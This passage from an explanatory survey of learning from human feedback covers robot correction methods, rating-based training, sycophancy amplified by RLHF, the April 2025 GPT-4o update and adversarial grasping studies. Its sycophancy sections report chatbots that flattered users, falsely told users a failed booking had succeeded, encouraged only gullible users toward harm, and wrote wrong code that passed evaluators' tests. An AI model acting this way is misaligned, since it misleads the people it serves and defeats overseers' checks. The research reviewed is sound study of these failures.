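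*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, called Recap, to a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert takes over in some of them. A second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The system marks an action as "positive" if it improves the prediction by more than a set amount and "negative" if it doesn't. It always marks the expert's corrections as positive, on the assumption that the expert is right. The policy trains on both kinds of action with the marks attached, and when the robot is put to use, developers prompt the policy for positive actions.

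Each round of training on cardboard box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers. The number of boxes assembled per hour dropped after the first round but doubled by the end of the second. Performance on a T-shirt and shorts task improved by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections. Amin and colleagues did not compare the same task with and without corrections in their main experiments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the expert. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes, because even experts give them inconsistently and cannot use them to improve subtle qualities such as speed.

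A follow-up method from 2026, RL Token, concentrated on the most delicate seconds of a task. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its movements, while a person judged each attempt and could take over. The success rate for inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that a robot using the same method learned to plug in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of its own data, and that half its final attempts were faster than any human demonstration.

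Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, tried to separate the reliable parts of a correction from the arbitrary ones. Operators who plug in a charger might agree closely on the plug's sideways position but differ in how fast they push it. For each component i of a movement, BEE predicts the corrected value hᵢ and how much people's corrections vary, σᵢ. It then limits a measure of how far the policy's action aᵢ departs from the correction:

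ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here D is the number of components. A departure of 2 mm adds 4 to the sum if σ is 1 mm, but only ¼ if σ is 4 mm. The policy therefore has to stay close to people's corrections where those corrections agree, but can look for better actions where they differ. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials, against 57.5% for the RL Token method with the same amount of data. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the results depended on the amount of data. RL Token reached 96.7% on the charger task when it had about three times as much.

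### Praise and criticism

Some helpers can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Someone who can't steer a robot arm can still press one button when it does well and another when it does badly. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER (2009) uses these signals to train a model H(s, a) that predicts how the person would rate action a in situation s, and then chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER doesn't calculate long-term consequences because it assumes that the person has already taken them into account. A single button press can therefore be more informative than a reward that arrives only at the end of the task.

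This works less well if the person's standards change. James MacGlashan and colleagues, who developed COACH (2017), found that people judge an action partly by comparing it with what the learner usually does. Suppose a robot's action is worth 0 if it leaves a box on the floor, 2 if it shelves the box crookedly and 4 if it shelves it straight. At first the robot leaves half the boxes on the floor and shelves the rest crookedly. It averages 1, so a crooked box is 1 better than usual and earns praise. Once the robot shelves 90% of boxes straight and 10% crookedly, it averages 3.8, so a crooked box is 1.8 worse than usual and earns criticism.

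Both ratings are honest, but TAMER would try to fit them with one fixed value for the crooked box. COACH treats a rating f as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the current policy's average, and updates the policy's parameters θ accordingly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s, and α sets the step size. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Recap estimates a similar quantity from the outcomes of attempts instead of a person's reactions.

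A rating does not show the learner a better action, so the learner has to find one by chance before anyone can praise it. Raters also reward whatever pleases them, which may include flattery from a chatbot.

### Which feedback taught chatbots most

Physical Intelligence considers compounding errors a smaller problem for language models, because they produce a fixed output instead of controlling a machine in a changing environment. But in a long conversation, a chatbot also has to continue from its own earlier replies. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected feedback in such conversations and compared what a chatbot could learn from each type.

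Xu and colleagues paid workers to ask two small chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes. Both bots searched the internet before replying. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. If a reply was unsatisfactory, the worker described the problem in free text and chose the kind of error, such as a poor search query or an overlooked search result. The worker then supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply. The researchers collected more than 210,000 messages this way, trained versions of the bots on different forms of feedback and had people judge the new replies.

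| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not (best method) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| A better reply | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Kind of error, with the missing piece | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Kind of error and satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Information about the kind of error improved both bots more than any other single form of feedback, although for SeeKeR it beat simple approval by only 1.2 points. It probably helped because developers could see which part of the system to repair. If the bot searched for "small dogs" when the user wanted hypoallergenic ones, a better query directly trains the search component, while a better final reply does not. The workers' error labels came with corrections, so the experiment does not show that the labels alone would have been enough.

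The weak result for free text may have more to do with the training method than with the comments. Xu and colleagues trained the bots to predict what the worker would write, which is an indirect way to learn from a complaint, and they thought better methods might be found. Simple approval did surprisingly well given the theoretical results on bandit feedback, since flagging one reply as bad leaves almost every other reply possible. But a model trained on many flags can learn what bad replies have in common, and the bot then only has to choose among replies it was already likely to produce.

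These bots had about 3 billion parameters and are now obsolete, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The practical trade-off remains more relevant. Detailed feedback taught the bots more, but Xu and colleagues warned that asking unpaid users for it might drive them away.

### What helpers leave out

Helpers are good at teaching a learner what the goal is and what competent work looks like. If they let the learner act for itself, they can also teach it to recover from its own mistakes. Helpers teach these things because they want the learner to succeed, but the same wish also causes the gaps in their teaching.

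A careful operator who always catches the tray at a tilt of ten degrees provides plenty of data on recovering from that tilt, but none on recovering from twenty degrees or dealing with broken glass. The more reliable she is, the less the robot learns about situations it will face without her. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates some of this work with a learned model that detects when a robot's practice has become unproductive and steers it back to a more promising state. This reduced human takeovers by 57% and raised success by 8.6%, but automatic intervention can also keep a robot away from states it will meet in use.

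Similarly, when a worker in the chatbot experiments corrected a reply, the conversation continued from the corrected version, because the bot might otherwise have got stuck in a series of poor replies. The bots therefore had little chance to learn how to rescue a conversation after several bad replies in a row.

Helpers also send few inputs meant to cause trouble. The workers in these experiments had a task to finish and no reason to mislead the bot. An operator who wants a robot to assemble a box will not snatch the cardboard away. Xu and colleagues expected hostile inputs and feedback to matter much more once the public could use such a system.

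### How to find the gap

A useful measure is the intervention rate, which Luo and colleagues calculate as the share of time steps in an attempt when a person is in control, averaged over the last 20 attempts. The rate fell to zero during training with HIL-SERL, but it did not fall steadily when the robot learned by copying corrections, which showed that the robot kept reaching situations it could not handle. A rate of zero is weaker evidence that a robot can cope alone, because it covers only the situations that arose in training, and the operator may also have become more tolerant or less attentive.

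Success rates recorded during training can also mislead. Luo and colleagues note that the copying policies were probably worse than their training curves indicated, because frequent takeovers turned failures into successes. Developers need a separate test in which nobody intervenes, as *ReF-HIL* (2026) used for its final policies.

Even that test may contain too few mistakes to show whether the robot can recover from them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting the failure recovery rate alongside the success rate. A developer can measure recovery by creating failures on purpose. Suppose a robot shelves 97 of 100 boxes, but when the test begins with a box already on the floor, it retrieves only 5 of 50. The robot has a high success rate because it rarely drops a box, but the low recovery rate shows that its helpers never taught it to retrieve one.

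Developers can also map where the learner has been. Luo and colleagues plotted the positions of the robot's gripper as it learned to insert the memory card. Over time, the visited positions formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, and inside it the system learned to distinguish sharply between good and bad actions. They attribute the robot's reliability to this funnel. The map also shows that the robot has hardly any experience outside the funnel, where a knock could push the gripper. However, a plot of two coordinates cannot show every gap in experience, because the lighting or the shape of the card may be new even when the position is familiar.

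Researchers can run a similar check on a language system by testing it on kinds of task that were absent from the feedback. Xu and colleagues did this using F1, an automatic score of how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. Training on both the kind of error and simple approval raised BlenderBot 2's score by 1.9 points on familiar tasks but by only 0.7 on new ones. For SeeKeR, the gains were 0.8 and 0.1. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but the difference suggests that much of what the helpers taught was specific to the tasks they had chosen. A second round of conversations increased SeeKeR's gain on new tasks to 0.7.

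Once developers find a gap, they can aim training at it. Amin and colleagues had a robot that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They began every attempt with the shirt in a position that tended to cause this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This worked because they already knew which starting position to use.

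## When people's approval teaches the wrong thing

A helper who approves of a bad answer trains the learner towards it. This does more harm than leaving a gap in the training, such as never showing a robot how to pick up a fallen box. In chatbots the best-known result is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or usefulness. Suppose a user plans to put her savings into her brother's restaurant and asks whether the plan is sound. She may be more pleased if the chatbot praises her loyalty than if it asks to see the accounts, and she may well give the praise a thumbs-up. Her rating then rewards bad advice, even though she is honest and wants good advice.

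### From votes to scores

A preference comparison records only which of two replies a rater chose. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model every reply has a score r, and the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

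When A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 62% when A scores 0.5 higher and to 95% when A scores 3 higher. Training the reward model adjusts its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A 62% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

The formula has no separate term for truth. If raters choose A partly because it is correct and partly because it is charming, the gap reflects both. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of the gap but does not remove the effect of charm.

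Random mistakes, unlike errors that most raters share, usually leave the better reply ahead. Suppose raters choose the better of two replies 90% of the time, and then a software fault flips 30% of the labels at random. The better reply wins only 66% of the recorded votes. It still has the higher score, but its lead shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7.

### How optimisation magnifies a small preference

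In this invented example, a user's question contains a mistake, and the model can go along with it (the flattering wrong answer) or correct it. The starting model gives the flattering answer 10% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering answer 62% of the time, so its score is 0.5 higher than the correction's.

A model that imitated the raters' choices would flatter 62% of the time. RLHF can go further, because it trains the model to raise its score. Developers maximise the average score minus a penalty, which is a weight w times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If p is the new probability of flattery, the quantity to maximise is

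0.5p − w · [p ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.9)]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(0.5/w)

With w = 0.1, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. The old odds were 1 to 9, so the new odds are about 16.5 to 1, and the model flatters about 94% of the time. The result depends heavily on the weight and on the starting model:

| Penalty weight w | Flattery after training, if it starts at 10% | If it starts at 1% |
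|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 60% |

The raters are the same in every row, so a developer who sees too much flattery may reduce it more by raising the penalty than by hiring more raters. But a higher penalty also limits the useful behavior raters can teach.

Real models can phrase an answer in countless ways. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition for this general case. They divide the replies to a user's false belief into those that agree with it and those that don't. At the optimum, agreement is more common than it was in the starting model exactly when

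average of e^(r/w) over agreeing replies > average of e^(r/w) over correcting replies

Each average weights replies by how often the starting model produces them. The invented example has only one reply of each kind, so the condition holds whenever more than half the raters prefer flattery. A 51% preference would raise flattery only from 10% to 14%.

A few very high-scoring replies among many can determine whether training increases or reduces agreement. Suppose every correcting reply scores 0, while 99% of the agreeing replies score −0.2 and the remaining 1% are so charming that they score 1. Agreeing replies have the lower average score, and with w = 1 training reduces agreement from 10% to 8.5%. With w = 0.1, the charming replies dominate the average of e^(r/w), and agreement rises to 96%. A developer who tested only the gentler training, with w = 1, would wrongly expect stronger training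 to reduce agreement too.

Shapira and colleagues checked the prediction on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

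### How much raters favour agreement

The invented figure of 62% may be too high or too low for real raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how far each reply in three large sets of human comparisons agreed with the user and whether agreement was warranted. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF set, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set built from raters in five countries. In all three sets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally.

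Raters' preference for agreeable replies was often strongest when the user was right, which does no harm. When the user was wrong, the datasets differed. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally reward flattery.

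Even a weak preference can be unsafe. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. In the invented example, that preference with w = 0.1 would raise flattery from 10% to about 81%. It matters whether the reward model learns to tell warranted from unwarranted agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that it might learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even from a dataset full of valid claims.

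Sycophancy also has causes other than human ratings. In the same work, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

Comparing such figures across studies is risky. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, 2025) found five approaches to measuring sycophancy, which included using invented user profiles and asking the model "Are you sure?". None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic.

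### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is an unusually detailed account of a product that went wrong in this way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

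The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

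The tests before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The measures in the user trials included thumbs-up ratings. A high thumbs-up rate for a model trained on such ratings shows that the training worked, but not that the replies improved.

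The case is strong evidence that a major developer can release a sycophantic model despite extensive testing. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings.

### Predicting the thumbs-up

Meta had more time to study what user ratings reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preference comparisons. The developers also trained smaller models to predict how users would respond to a reply, such as by giving it a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

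In a small study, the predicted thumbs-up seemed a good guide because it correlated highly with the annotators' reward model and rose from version 7 to version 12. But the reward model also measures approval, so agreement with it is not an independent check on quality. Despite the favorable results, Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning, and they gave four reasons.

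- Users often don't rate a helpful clarifying question but do rate the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on their ratings therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so flattery gets credit for whatever came before it.
- The proportion of positive ratings differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict ratings quite well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
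- A user who is already pleased may approve of a mediocre reply. The predictor then learns to look at the mood of earlier messages.

Approval can teach the wrong thing even when users are careful. Someone who thanks a chatbot for a good evening's conversation is honestly rating the whole conversation rather than the last message.

Version 12 was over-optimised. On user prompts, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with a win rate of 50–65% for successful versions. On internal prompts, the win rate was only 43.7%. When Meta tested version 12 on users, a measure of how many people engaged hardly changed (+0.05%), and a measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. The developers have since treated a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts,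 as a warning. The problem lay in the reward as a whole, so version 12 does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up model.

Meta still uses predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but only to help rank candidate replies. Its models write several replies to each prompt, and the developers keep the best one if it scores high enough. They then train the next version on the selected replies.

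Most of the later versions increased engagement, but engagement is not the same as benefit to users. The project's seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, against 68.0% for the model it was built from. The drop may matter little for a chat character, but the annotators' approval did not reveal it.

### Manipulation of a few users

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them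 out of the trip.

In another setting, the simulated users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some were gullible and rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% were gullible, the trained chatbot identified them from their background information and encouraged only them. A reward model scores a reply in its context, so the highest-scoring reply can be harmful for one user and sound for another.

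Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would. Language models generated the simulated users' reactions, and the researchers describe one of their settings as unrealistic.

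### More convincing without being more correct

A rater can also approve of a wrong answer because she can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this more likely. They trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

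| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; raters without a time limit | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple automatic tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. Wen and colleagues observed that the trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator thought of, despite being wrong.

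These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They say they do not doubt that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also co-wrote the study of manipulated users. But the percentages in the table are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads evaluators.

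### Raters who don't notice a swap

Developers who want to check a rating can ask the rater to explain it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether such explanations are reliable. Fifty online participants repeatedly chose the better of two chatbot replies and then justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected reply as the one chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, this participant praised it as specific and accurate.

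Psychologists call this effect *choice blindness*. It suggests that a sensible explanation is poor evidence that a rater had a firm preference. It doesn't prove that the original choices were wrong, and the page gave participants no chance to compare the two replies again. The sample was also small, and other researchers would need to repeat the experiment with trained annotators.

Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in part of its training data. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced a small model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for one model and 33% for another. This difference follows from the Bradley-Terry formula, under which random swaps shrink the gaps long before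 they reverse them, while accuracy falls only when a gap reverses. Developers who track only accuracy may therefore miss a serious loss of information.

Errors on close calls did more harm than errors on easy ones. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Honest raters are most likely to make mistakes on close calls, and someone giving deliberately false ratings could also target them.

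### Remedies and the evidence for them

Checking answers against facts removes the rater's taste from the reward. As a comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness, which they measured with an answer key for the questions and the full set of tests for the programs. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. The principle is sound even if the experiment's code was flawed, because a flattering wrong answer gets no reward when it is graded against an answer key.

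An incomplete check can still miss errors. The programming reward in the disputed experiment used only two of the average of 34 tests available for each problem, so a program could earn full reward and still be wrong. Many questions also have no answer key. A developer can check the arithmetic in advice about a family restaurant but not whether the advice was suitably frank.

Giving raters more time may not solve the problem. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after training. Those evaluators had only three minutes, so the result does not show whether unhurried evaluators would have been fooled too. Tools did not prevent mistakes in the programming task, where evaluators could run the code and write their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558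 seconds against 540) but made more mistakes. Neither finding is conclusive, because the training itself is in dispute.

Extra raters may be more useful for testing than for training. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous pairs. On a test set with unanimous labels, both were right about 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a model without this training. On a test set with single labels, training seemed to have almost no effect, because the annotators' disagreements hid the improvement.

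Developers can also change who gives the ratings and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative raters and a better balance between cases that call for agreement and cases that call for correction. The low preference for agreement in Community Alignment is encouraging, but that dataset differs from the others in its questions and instructions as well as its raters. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

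Another proposal is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the flattering answer's advantage and return flattery to 10%. Shapira and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model with it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, and a strongly optimised model may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

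Replacing human raters with AI judges has produced mixed results. When Williams and colleagues used an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data, harmful behaviour decreased in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Wu asked AI judges to reconsider a choice under explicit social pressure, and the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time. An AI judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from judges told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. Its inappropriate agreement was 3 percentage points higher than that of models whose judges were told to play these qualities down.

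Meta's practice of using user signals only for ranking limits how far one round of training can shift the model. In the invented example, suppose the model writes four replies and the developers keep a flattering one whenever one appears. The chance that at least one reply flatters is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, well below the 94% that direct optimisation produced. But if the next version learns to flatter 34% of the time and the developers repeat the procedure, the figure rises to 81%. Ranking therefore slows the drift toward flattery but doesn't stop it unless another score counteracts it. At Meta, the annotators' preference model partly counteracts it. Engagement recovered after version 12, but the developers had also capped the win rate and changed their data, so the recovery can't be credited to ranking alone.

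After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. These checks give the developer a chance to notice sycophancy before the public does, though they don't correct the training signal. The tests need questions where the answer that pleases the user differs from the one that helps her, and a grader who can tell the two apart.

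## Human adversaries in robot training

A robot that practises grasping alone usually counts a grasp as a success if the object leaves the table, so a loose grip near the top of a bottle gets the same credit as a firm one around the middle. A human adversary can expose weak grips by trying to make the bottle slip. Whether it falls doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas people who rate answers can approve of a bad one.

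### A robot that snatches from itself

In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained a two-armed Baxter robot to grasp objects by having it attack its own grasps. After one arm picked up an object, the robot tried to dislodge it by shaking that arm in one of 15 ways or snatching the object with the other arm in one of 36 ways. One neural network learned to choose grasps, and another learned to choose the attack most likely to succeed. A grasp that lifted the object received less reward if the attacking network predicted that its attack would dislodge the object.

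The robot started with data from 40,000 earlier grasp attempts and made about 11,000 more against the adversary. Pinto and colleagues also trained a comparison model on 56,000 ordinary attempts, as if two robots had collected data side by side. They tested both models on ten unfamiliar objects, with ten tries each. The model trained with the adversary picked up the object in 82% of tries, compared with 68% for the other model. With a fifth of the gripping force, the figures were 65% and 47%.

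The gain varied by object. At full force, successes with one toy water gun rose from 3 to 8 out of 10 tries, but successes with a hand tool fell from 10 to 6.

### Ten minutes with a human attacker

In 2019, Duan and colleagues asked whether a person could replace the second arm. They expected people to be better attackers, because a person can see an object's shape and guess where the grip is weak. Their 25 participants used a keyboard to attack a simulated Baxter robot.

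The study treats training as a game between two players who take turns. The robot receives an image of the table from above and chooses where to grasp and at what angle. If it lifts the object, the person pulls the object in one of six directions with a fixed force. The robot then receives a reward:

r = R(robot) − α · R(human)

R(robot) is 1 if the robot lifts the object and 0 if it doesn't. R(human) is 1 if the person pulls the object out of the gripper and 0 otherwise. This gives three cases:

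- r = 0 if the robot fails to lift the object;
- r = 1 if it lifts the object and keeps hold of it;
- r = 1 − α if it lifts the object and loses it to the person.

The weight α sets how much reward the robot loses when the person pulls the object away. Training moves the network's score for each grasp towards that grasp's average reward. If a grasp lifts the object with probability p, and the person then pulls it away with probability q, the average reward is p(1 − αq).

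Suppose a loose grip lifts a bottle 90% of the time but loses it to 80% of a person's pulls, while a firm grip lifts it 80% of the time and loses it to 10% of pulls. Without an adversary, the loose grip scores 0.9 and the firm grip 0.8, so the robot chooses the loose one. With a penalty of α = 0.5 for each lifted bottle the person pulls away, the scores are 0.54 and 0.76, and the robot chooses the firm one. But if the person were strong enough to pull the bottle away every time, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.40, and the robot would go back to the loose grip.

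An attacker who always wins teaches the robot nothing about which grip is better. Duan and colleagues set the force so that a pull would succeed only against an unstable grasp. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, said in an article by USC's Viterbi engineering school that the robot "needs to be challenged but still be allowed to succeed".

The network had already learned to grasp other objects, so participants had grasps to disrupt from the start. Each participant trained the robot on a single object in a single orientation for five batches of nine attempts, which took about ten minutes. The researchers asked participants to make the robot fail and did not mention that it was learning from them. For comparison, one robot trained against a simulated adversary that learned to snatch the object, and another practised alone.

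After training, each robot made 50 grasps, and a script applied a random pull to the object each time. The table shows the percentage of grasps that succeeded and withstood the pull. The human column shows the average across five participants per object.

| Object | Human adversary | Simulated adversary | No adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40.0% | 38% | 4% |
| Stick | 67.2% | 54% | 18% |
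| T-shape | 46.8% | 54% | 34% |
| Round nut | 46.0% | 50% | 40% |
| Half-nut | 36.0% | 38% | 36% |
| Average | 47.2% | 46.8% | 26.4% |

The bottle and the stick account for about four-fifths of the average gain from a human adversary. Duan and colleagues explain that a robot can easily lift these objects with a poor grip, so a robot practising alone was slow to find a good one. The two nuts have curved parts that hold firmly in the gripper, and the robot practising alone found these by luck. So a human adversary is most useful when an object has few firm grips and many weak ones that still lift it.

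Human adversaries also made the robots better at lifting objects, which happens before the pull. Robots trained with them lifted the object in 67.2% of tests on average, compared with 47.2% for robots that practised alone. Of the objects lifted, 70% stayed in the grip when pulled if the robot had trained with human adversaries, and 56% if it had practised alone. The total gain therefore came in roughly equal parts from lifting objects more often and holding them more firmly.

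Differences on single objects may be due to chance. The five participants who trained a robot on the T-shape got results from 28% to 62%, although they all followed the same procedure. The study reports only one result per object for each of the other two conditions.

### What the grasping study leaves open

The human adversaries did no better on average than the simulated one, which costs nothing to run once a developer has built it. One reason is that attacking a bad grip often takes no insight, since almost any pull would dislodge a badly held bottle. But some grips on the stick failed only when someone pulled along its length, and with that object people did teach the robot more than the simulated adversary did. Another reason is that a participant who ended up wanting to help the robot stopped using the pulls that seemed difficult for it.

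A more determined attacker might do better. One of the researchers acted as the attacker for 200 training attempts on all five objects, in random positions and orientations. The robot then succeeded in 34% of disturbed tests, compared with 22% after the same amount of training with the simulated adversary. This is weak evidence, because there was only one run of each kind and the attacker had helped to design the experiment.

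The study also cannot show that hostile people teach a robot better than helpful ones, because it had no condition in which a person helped the robot. USC Viterbi's article reports a success rate of 52% with a human adversary and 26.5% with "a human collaborator". The 52% matches the result of the researcher's own run when measured without disturbances, but the published paper describes no collaborator. A helper could have spent the ten minutes moving the gripper to the best place on the stick, and might have taught the robot faster.

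It is also unclear how the method would work outside the simulator. A robot in a public place would meet many attackers, and they would not be limited to six directions and a fixed force.

### An attacker and a helper in one demonstration

When someone snatches a bottle from a robot's gripper, the robot learns that its grip was bad but isn't shown a better one. *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having one person operate the robot remotely while another interferes. The second person may move a piece of fruit when the gripper comes within 15 cm of it, shift the plate the fruit should go on, or change the instruction after the robot has picked the fruit up. The operator adapts and finishes the task. The recording therefore contains both the disturbance and a skilled response to it, which a model can learn by imitation.

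No learner runs during this process, so the attacker tests the operator rather than the model. Developers can therefore reuse the recordings for any model, but the disturbances do not target a particular model's weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues collected similar amounts of ordinary and adversarial data for a task in which a robot places fruit on a plate.

| | Ordinary data | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
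| Episodes | 120 | 80 |
| Frames | 90,000 | 96,000 |
| Recording time per episode | 25 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Extra labelling time per episode | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Total time | 70 minutes | 73 minutes |

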